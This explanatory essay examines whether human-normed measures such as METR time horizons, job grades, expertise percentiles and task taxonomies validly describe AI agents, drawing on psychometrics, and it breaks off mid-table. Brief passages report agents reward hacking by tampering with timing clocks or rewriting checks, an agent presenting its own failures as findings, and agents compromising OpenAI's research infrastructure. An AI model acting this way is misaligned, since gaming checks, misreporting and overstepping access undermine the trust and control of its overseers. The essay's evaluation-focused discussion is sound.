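# Human job levels, task lengths and occupations as measures of AI agents

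## What it means to measure AI by human work

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal. Companies that build agents and researchers who test them often describe an agent's ability by comparing it with a human worker. For example, a laboratory announces an AI "research intern", or an evaluator reports that a system can finish software tasks that take a skilled programmer a working day. These measures are human-normed, meaning that they state AI capability in units that come from human workers, such as a job grade, hours of expert time or a share of an occupation's tasks.

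Job levels, task lengths and occupations are easy to grasp, which is most of their appeal as measures of AI, but it is less clear what they measure. People read a figure such as "a week of expert work" as evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve, as a forecast about jobs and as a warning.

### Agents, benchmarks and baselines

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an agent can keep working for minutes or hours. If a user asks why a program crashes, an agent can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. People now give agents sizeable tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers Codex, the company's coding agent, and reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those hours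 from transcripts, so OpenAI treats the estimates as directional rather than exact. The figure counts requests whether or not the agent succeeded.

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another, so a test result describes the model and scaffold together. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, first tries a new model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold. It then runs the real test, with six independent attempts at each task.

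That test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, meaning the time or score of people who attempted the same tasks under stated conditions. "Human level" means little unless the reader knows who those people were and how much they knew when they started. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do its tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, but they lack an employee's familiarity with the project. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

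Scores can also mislead because agents cheat, obtaining a score without doing the task that the designers meant to set. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock that times it, or an agent asked to fix a bug might rewrite the check that would have exposed it. Researchers call this reward hacking. An automatic scorer may record it as a success, and any comparison with the human baseline is then worthless because the agent didn't do the task that the human did. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in its runs, and several human reviewers decide which runs to rescore. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an AI review of the reasoning of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, detected many cases.

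### Why evaluators turned from exams to work

For years, the usual AI benchmark resembled an exam. The best-known was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores on it rose. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. That left little room for improvement, and companies stopped reporting MMLU scores.

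The field's word for this is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when the top models bunch near the highest score anyone has observed and their differences are too small to tell from noise. To put a number on it they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

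*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and the saturation index is *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An index near 1 means that the test no longer separates the leading models. On a test of 10,000 questions, for example, the best model might score 92% and the fifth 90%. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately treat a large test as smaller than it is, using the square root of its size (here 100), so the uncertainty is about four percentage points. *R* is then about 0.5 and *S* about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth model had scored 80%, *S* would be close to zero.

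Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence for this is weak. If a test was good, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

Evaluators have postponed the problem by writing many harder exams, but a percentage score still has no meaning outside its own test. A model that gets 90% on MMLU and 45% on a harder exam has not lost half its ability, and an employer or regulator cannot learn from either score what work the model could do. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed a new metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because they found the real-world meaning of benchmark scores unclear despite rapid progress on the benchmarks.

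Their answer was to time people. If a task takes an expert eight hours, one can say so without reference to any particular test, and a two-second task and an eight-hour task sit on one scale. Lee notes that GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5, from 2025, tasks of about three hours, a ratio of 5,400. No pair of exam scores would allow that comparison. (Whether a task that takes 5,400 times as long is 5,400 times as hard is a separate matter.)

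A common scale also makes it possible to state a rate of growth. A quantity that grows exponentially with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In April 2026, Lee put the doubling time of task length at six or seven months, which means growth by a factor of between three and four a year. Coverage of METR's newer figures in November gave 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Small changes in *d* therefore make a large difference to forecasts.

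Benchmarks that measure tasks by human time can still saturate. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, could do tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was imprecise because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rates, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and it requires someone with the right skills who is willing to take a month off to do it.

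### Four human yardsticks

Hours of expert time are one of several human units for measuring AI. The oldest and least precise is the job grade, which employers define by the scope of the work, how vague the assignment may be and how much supervision the person needs. An intern gets a defined problem and a supervisor who checks in often, while a senior researcher may get only a goal. OpenAI is using a job grade when it calls a system a research intern.

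Task length measures a task's difficulty by how long humans need to complete it, regardless of how long the agent runs. One task in METR's suite, for example, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies while keeping all its functions. Human programmers need about eight hours for it, so an agent that completes it gets credit for an eight-hour task even if it finishes in one hour.

A task taxonomy lists the tasks that make up occupations, so that people can assess which ones AI does or could do. The main example is O*NET, a US database that covers the whole economy. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar list for AI research, with six phases from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used that list to sort the output of the company's own coding agents. Use of the agents had grown in every category since January,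 but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it.

Finally, one can give agents work that somebody is paid to do and judge the results as an employer or client would. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of Epoch AI did this with their own organisation's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. They report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to a human employee. But the work on every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. Epoch did hand over one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time.

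### Capability, employment and danger

People using any of the four measures can easily confuse how capable a system is, whether it could do a particular job, and how dangerous it is. An answer to one of these questions is evidence about the others, but it can be weak.

An AI system's capability consists of which tasks it can complete, how reliably and under what conditions. A job involves more than a set of tasks, and METR states that an eight-hour time horizon (its name for the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time) does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and security, and they suit a newcomer with no background knowledge. A computer can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

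The gap shows up even within programming. METR (2025) gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed a subset of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. That model is now very old, and the 38% would be far higher today, but agents still make this kind of error. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it limited output length so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test, which would worry an employer more than the original mistake.

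Comparisons with human work measure danger even less directly, because danger depends not only on a system's capability but also on what access it has, what it tends to do with that access and what safeguards are in place. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one relevant threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is reached when overall AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work is plausibly the cause. Because the threshold isn't defined by job title, a system might push a laboratory past it by speeding up everyone who works there, even if it couldn't do any single job there itself.

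AI agents can also cause harm before they reach a higher job level. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It announced the "research intern" later, in September, and nobody could have predicted the July incident from a ranking of job levels.

Human comparisons are still useful. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers expert time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Cotra works at METR and so has a stake in this, but the point seems right, since an outsider learns more from "five hours of a software engineer's work" than from "90%". The comparison becomes misleading when the outsider takes it as an answer to the second or third question.

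### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the main result, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

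Laboratories also use job titles to set their goals. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next milestone is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Human direction can include stepping in during a task, which the same report says happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

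OpenAI published further figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, and that results varied widely with the type of work. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

One set of tests suggests that the leading agents can complete tasks that take a person about a week, but records from a laboratory's daily work show that, working unaided, they fail more than half the time at tasks that take a person an afternoon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times what OpenAI observes internally and 41 times what Google does, and concludes that the charts are wrong. But both sets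 of numbers could be right if an hour of human work in a tidy, self-contained test isn't equivalent to an hour in the middle of somebody's project.

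## What a valid measure has to show

Whether an hour of work in a test is equivalent to an hour in the middle of somebody's project is a question about measurement. Psychologists were arguing about such questions decades before anyone tested AI. They wanted to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, so they needed a way to check whether a test described as an anxiety test actually measured anxiety.

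### Constructs and validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people supposedly have and that their test performance reflects. Some tests don't need a construct because they are only used to predict an outcome. If an employer uses a wooden-block puzzle to choose workers, scores on the puzzle only need to correlate dependably with how well people later do the job, which psychologists call predictive validity. A typing test for typists is a sample of the work itself, so the main thing to check is whether the sample is representative (content validity). Construct validity matters when people interpret a score as a sign of a quality that no single outcome captures.

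In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. But a psychologist who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Suppose that X also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition theory now looks unlikely. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws linking a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. A construct with few links in its network has a loose meaning, and "ability to do an entry-level researcher's job", as a property of an AI system, has few links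 so far.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. An irrelevant factor can make a test too hard, as when a history exam uses difficult English and some candidates are still learning the language, or too easy, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. Both kinds of irrelevant factor occur in AI evaluation. An agent may fail a task because it can't operate a badly designed web page, or pass because the answer was in its training data. Messick treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself, so a test that is valid for people may not be valid for AI.

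Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help deciding which kind to collect, which tempts researchers to collect whatever is easiest. Kane proposed writing out the reasoning from a score to a conclusion or decision, with all its assumptions, and then gathering evidence on the assumptions that look weakest.

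Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, propose a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. A correlation between the attribute and the results isn't enough. They also treat validity as all-or-nothing, whereas Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treats it as a matter of degree.

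Job grades are harder to justify under the causal account than under the others. A person who passes a programming test probably did so through skill, but an agent may have passed through skill, a memorised answer or a tampered clock. There may also be no single property in the agent that corresponds to "intern level". *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. A company could carefully assess agents against its definition of an intern and still lack a legitimate construct, if "intern" is a poor way to divide up what agents can do. Kane's approach is more practical here because it lets people use a score without first settling what properties a language model has. But the causal question is worth keeping, since reviewers investigate it when they check an agent's run for cheating.

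### Ranks, intervals and ratios

Even a sound measure may not support the arithmetic that people do with it. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean equal differences, but zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one object can be twice as long as another.

Job grades are ordinal, meaning they rank jobs but don't measure the distance between them. An employer can number five grades 1 to 5, or 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, without changing their order. So if AI rises two grades in one year and two more in the next, the grades don't show whether it progressed at the same speed in both years.

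Hours are a ratio scale for time, so the factor of 5,400 between the lengths of GPT-2's tasks and GPT-5's is meaningful. As a measure of difficulty, hours are ordinal at best, and sometimes not even that. Copying out 100 pages takes ten times as long as copying out ten, but it is not much harder. Comparisons between agents can therefore depend on how time is converted into difficulty. Suppose that agent A completes a one-hour task and a 16-hour task, while agent B completes two four-hour tasks. A is well ahead on average hours, 8.5 to 4, but the two agents tie if each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. Knowing only which tasks are harder is not enough to decide which calculation is right.

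One person's task times also can't be converted into another's at a fixed rate, the way metres can be converted into feet. A newcomer might need two hours for each of two tasks, while somebody who knows the project needs 20 minutes for one and 110 minutes for the other, more than five times as long. METR has good reasons to time newcomers, but the choice of whom to time determines which tasks count as equally long.

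### Item response theory and measurement invariance

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that put the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers on one scale. The simplest version gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is about 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and about 27% if it is one unit lower. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from a record of who got which item right. Only the difference *θ* − *b* matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. If the model fits, the result is therefore an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. A 50% time horizon uses a similar idea, except that human completion time stands in for *b*, so only ability is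 estimated from the AI system's results.

Even within one group, which of two items is harder can depend on the test taker. A richer model multiplies *θ* − *b* by a slope *a*, which describes how sharply an item separates strong test takers from weak ones. If one item has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, and another has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, a weak test taker with *θ* = −1 has a 38% chance of getting the first item right and a 5% chance on the second. For a strong test taker with *θ* = 2, the chances are 73% and 95%, so the order of difficulty reverses.

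Comparing two groups requires a further condition, measurement invariance. Two test takers with the same ability must have the same chance on each item, whichever group they belong to:

P(success on item *i* | *θ*, human) = P(success on item *i* | *θ*, AI), for every item *i*

If an item has a difficulty of −1 for people and +1 for AI systems, a person with an ability of 0 will pass it 73% of the time, while a system with the same ability will pass it 27% of the time. Test publishers look for such items when they compare groups of people. For example, they would drop a physics question if second-language speakers did worse on it than native speakers who were equally good at physics.

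The clearest failures of invariance between people and language models come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also did not group into the five traits as human answers do. A common check of whether a test's items correlate with one another still gave good results, so a researcher using only that check would have missed the problem.

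*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores were moderately stable when the wording changed, but they did not match the models' behaviour, and some correlated negatively with it. These results are only indirect evidence about job levels or task lengths, because questionnaires depend on self-description, unlike programming tasks. They do show that a test can give stable scores for AI without measuring what it measures in people.

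### Human abilities come in bundles

Tests of people can be short because human abilities correlate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, while reaction time and two tests of perception fall outside this cluster. A good score on some parts of a cluster is evidence that the person would also do well on the others.

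Professional exams rely on the fact that human abilities tend to occur together. A lawyer who passes a bar exam has shown knowledge of the law on paper, but clients also assume that the lawyer can follow a conversation, remember last week's meeting, and notice that a document is missing and ask for it. Examiners don't test these abilities because nearly everyone who can pass the exam has them. People can infer even more untested abilities from a job grade, since an employee who holds one has usually worked under a manager's supervision for months. An AI system can pass the exam without having the untested abilities.

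Suppose that an exam score and some untested skill correlate at 0.7 among people. The best linear guess for a person two standard deviations above average on the exam is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average on the skill. Among AI systems, the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.9, and the average levels might be different too. Until somebody measures these, an AI system's exam score can't be used to estimate its skill.

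*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) goes further and argues that reading such scores as measurements of human-like traits is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing something is. Test designers calibrate their tests on a particular human population, and nobody has shown that the tests work outside it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already objected that developers can look at the tasks in an intelligence test, work out the abstract solution themselves and write it into a program, as happened with ANALOGY in the 1960s. Both papers call for tests designed for AI, though the 2019 paper would borrow a good deal from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

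These arguments are strong against claims like "this model has an IQ of 130", but weaker against a test made up of work tasks. A company that wants a working program can run it to see whether it works, and doesn't need to know whether the agent that wrote it has human-like intelligence. But the company can't safely infer from the program that the agent can do the rest of a programmer's job.

### The argument in four premises

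Kane's method can be applied to a claim such as "this agent completes tasks that take an expert a week, so its developer needs stricter safeguards". The claim depends on four premises:

1. Ranking: the human scale ranks work by how difficult it is for people.
2. Transfer: the same order holds for AI.
3. Generalisation: results on the sampled tasks extend to the whole job.
4. Use: the result supports the decision that somebody makes with it.

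Ranking fails if some tasks are long only because they are tedious, and generalisation fails if the test tasks are tidier than the job. Use has to be judged separately because a score can be accurate and still be the wrong basis for a decision. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, against the tradition of Messick, that support for what a score means and support for what people do with it are different concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back.

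Transfer is easiest to see in an example. The numbers here are invented.

| Task | Human time | Human success | Agent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out from a colleague which of two data files is current, and label it | 15 minutes | 98% | 40% |
| Write a script that merges two spreadsheets | 1 hour | 95% | 90% |
| Fix a bug in an unfamiliar program | 3 hours | 88% | 85% |
| Translate a well-tested program into another language | 8 hours | 75% | 95% |

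Ranking holds, since the tasks that take people longer are also the ones at which they fail more often. But the agent does best on the longest task and worst on the shortest, perhaps because it guesses which file is current when it should ask. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

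Here *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the difference between a task's rank in difficulty for people and its rank for the agent. The differences are 3, 0, 0 and 3, so *ρ* = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. A manager who saw the 95% and gave the agent every shorter task would get the wrong label 60% of the time. The agent failed at a task that was in the test, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the problem.

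Transfer requires less than full measurement invariance. If every task were easier for AI than for people by the same amount, the difference would look like higher ability. If the gaps in difficulty between tasks were larger or smaller for AI but the order stayed the same, invariance would fail but transfer would still hold. A manager could still use the human scale to decide which tasks to hand over first, although "performs like a person at the eight-hour level" would no longer have an exact meaning.

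The evidence on whether the order does stay the same is mixed. *RIDE* (2025) compared the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions for 35 language models with the difficulty levels that people had assigned to them. The rank correlation was 0.34, which is positive but weak. Human ratings of this kind are rough, so noise may account for part of the gap. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews research that uses models as stand-ins for students, and reports that they can reproduce much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. In a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were. (An underestimate of equal size on every question would leave the order intact.)

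*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated short-answer marking, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well language models marked it. People tend to disagree when a question or its marking guide is ambiguous, while models can make errors because of children's spelling or small changes in the prompt. All three sources concern school-style questions. The order of difficulty might fail to carry over from people to models on those questions but still carry over for software jobs, or the reverse.

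### How AI benchmarks measure up

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the designers of AI benchmarks deal with such problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for mentions of both benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to narrow the results to 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

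Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is more than luck. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The experts' judgements were only moderately consistent. When two people coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also stops at 2024, before most of the current tests of agents. Its percentages roughly describe common practice in the field and don't show that any particular benchmark is invalid.

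One of their examples shows how a human exam can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This matters little for human contestants, because anyone who can solve the problems can also multiply larger numbers, given time. Language models without tools often made mistakes with large numbers, so their AIME scores did not predict how they would do on the same problems with less convenient numbers.

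Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, trace many weak evaluations to a failure to define explicitly what is being measured. They distinguish a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term, from a systematised concept, which is an explicit definition that specifies what one would observe. Evaluators should settle that definition before they build an instrument and take measurements. For "entry-level researcher", the background concept includes reading papers, running experiments, taking criticism and learning on the job. A laboratory that goes straight from the phrase to a set of coding tasks has chosen a definition without stating it, which makes the choice hard for outsiders to challenge. Wallach and colleagues also insist that evaluators check validity again whenever they use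 an instrument in a new context, which would include applying a measure designed for people to AI.

Checks of this kind can change how a score should be interpreted. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model, so a reader may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

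### Prediction without a construct

A defender of human-normed measures can accept most of these criticisms and keep using the measures, for the same reason that the employer keeps using the blocks. If longer time horizons go along with more useful work in practice, a planner may not need to know exactly what a time horizon measures. Scientists have often relied on measures in this way. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted the expansion of mercury as a measure of temperature because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. The theory that explained the link came later, when the thermometer was already a better guide to temperature than the hand. Similarly, people accepted early intelligence tests because the scores tended to match teachers' judgements.

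A predictor can be far off and still be useful if it is always off by the same factor. If Naam's factor of 33 between benchmarks and OpenAI's daily work stayed constant, anyone could divide by it, but nobody knows whether it will. A correlation can also collapse when people start to train for the test. Cronbach and Meehl recall a rule that a test remains a good measure if coaching improves schoolwork as well as test scores, but was a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves only the scores. AI companies have a strong incentive to train on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, so by this rule, gains on those benchmarks should be compared with gains in ordinary work.

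Predicting outcomes from a score also requires data on past outcomes. A laboratory can find out within weeks whether its engineers accept more code from agents with higher scores. But Cronbach and Meehl observe that test users often have to forecast behaviour in situations for which no correlation is available, and must then reason from a construct. Decisions about severe harm from AI agents are of this kind, because there are too few cases to show which scores precede a disaster. Anyone who cites a time horizon or a job grade as a warning of such harm therefore has to justify their claim about what it measures.

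## Job grades and levels of expertise

Job grades are the least precise of the measures that compare AI agents with people, but two companies use them in their safety policies. Anthropic set a threshold for AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, and OpenAI set one for AI that helps as much as a mid-career engineer would. Both took the terms from the job ladders that employers use to decide pay, promotion and how closely to supervise employees.

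### What an employer certifies with a grade

A job ladder is an employer's description of what it expects at each grade. The wording differs between companies, but ladders for research and engineering tend to cover similar ground. This is a simplified example:

| | Intern | Entry-level researcher | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One defined problem | Part of a project, for weeks at a time | A whole line of research |
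| Ambiguity | Supervisor sets the question and often the method | Supervisor sets the goal | Chooses which questions to ask |
| Supervision | Every day or two | About once a week | Occasional, mostly about priorities |
| Judgement | Notices that something looks wrong and asks | Knows when a result is sound enough to report | Knows when to abandon a project |
| Learning | Picks up the tools | Picks up the team's code and priorities | Trains other people |

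An employer can't observe most of a candidate's abilities in an interview. It hires on a guess, watches the person work for months and promotes them when they seem able to handle the next grade. A grade therefore summarises a track record. Like a pass in a professional exam, it is also evidence of abilities that nobody writes down, such as telling whether a computer has finished a job.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to apply to AI. A new researcher who is corrected after misreading a chart probably won't make the same mistake again. A language model doesn't change when a user corrects it, unless the scaffold saves a note or the developer trains a new version, so a manager may have to repeat the correction the next week. Although "entry-level" describes where a person starts, a model with that label stays at that level until its developer replaces it.

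Grades don't carry over reliably between employers. Anthropic's entry-level researchers are at L4, while Google's new graduate engineers usually start at L3. An outsider who reads that a model is "not yet an L4" needs to know which company's scale is meant and what that company expects of an L4.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

One way to avoid these difficulties is to compare systems with people directly, without reference to jobs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. A system is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The level below "competent" is "emerging", for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The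 percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues rate narrow systems separately from general ones. In 2023 they classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a superhuman narrow system, and ChatGPT as an emerging general one. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from using AI as a tool to letting it act as an agent. Job grades combine skill and autonomy, since people in higher grades are expected to be better at the work and get less supervision.

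Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave to only a few partners, contains a rare percentile comparison with a well-described group of people. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had asked 57 people to use a few measurements to predict how well RNA sequences function, and then to design better sequences. They came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and had two to three hours. The model's average score over eight attempts was above the 90th percentile for prediction and the 75th for design, but did not exceed the best person's score on either. On this short task, the model therefore rates as an expert at prediction and at least competent at design on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

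With 57 people, the 90th percentile means beating about 51 of them, which is a reasonable measurement. But an evaluator can't distinguish the 99th percentile from beating everybody, so "virtuoso" and "superhuman" become the same level. Telling them apart would require hundreds of skilled volunteers for every task. Dyno has also been collecting its human results since 2018, so some of the 57 presumably used much older methods than a specialist would use now.

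A model can also reach a high percentile on a test and still have obvious weaknesses in the work the test covers. On a set of hard virology questions, experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gives that model's score as 48.3%. More than a dozen specialists tried to use Opus 4.6 as a colleague in biology. They found it fast and broad, but they complained of invented citations, overconfidence and poor judgement about which ideas were plausible.

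### Apprentice tasks and expert tasks

Evaluators of cybersecurity skills often label tasks by level of human expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, in bands that include apprentice, practitioner and expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute put models' average success on apprentice tasks at about 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could complete even one expert task, which usually requires a person with more than ten years of experience. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert tasks.

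These bands are easier to check than a job title, because an outsider can look at a task and dispute its label. They also show rapid progress clearly. But completing expert tasks does not show that a system is an expert. The ten years describe how long a person usually takes to acquire the knowledge, and a model may have got it from its training data. A security expert also decides which systems to examine, tells a client what a flaw means for the business and knows when to stop before something breaks, and test tasks usually leave out most of this work.

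The scoring rule matters as well. Anthropic divides its own hacking challenges into easy, medium, hard and expert, using a score for difficulty and rough human times. "Medium", for instance, means about 1.5 to 4 hours. Opus 4.6 solved all 13 web challenges and 16 of the 18 in cryptography, where "solved" means that at least one of 30 attempts worked. If a model has a 10% chance on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 30 is

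1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

so a model that fails nine times out of ten will usually get full credit. For a defender that is a sensible way to count, since an attacker may be able to try 30 times. For an employer it would be an odd definition of a practitioner. Mythos Preview went some way towards settling the question of reliability two months later, when it solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from a public set, Cybench, on every one of ten attempts.

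### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Job titles are the most ambitious way to apply a human level to AI, because they refer to everything in the ladder at once. Anthropic has used one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about which safeguards its models need. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI systems.

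If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write a detailed argument that it had identified the risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and had reduced them enough. Anthropic describes the threshold as very high. A model wouldn't reach it just by being able to do most of a junior researcher's short tasks, because the job also requires sound work over long periods.

Anthropic first tried to settle the matter with tests, which it used in one direction only. An entry-level researcher should be able to do these tasks, so a model that fails them can't replace one. A model that passes may still be unable to do the rest of the job. The approach is logically sound, but it stops giving any information once models pass. Several of the pass marks came with an estimate of how long a human expert would need to reach the same result:

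| Test | Pass mark and estimated human time | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 300×, 40 hours | 190× (427× in an experimental scaffold) | 399× |
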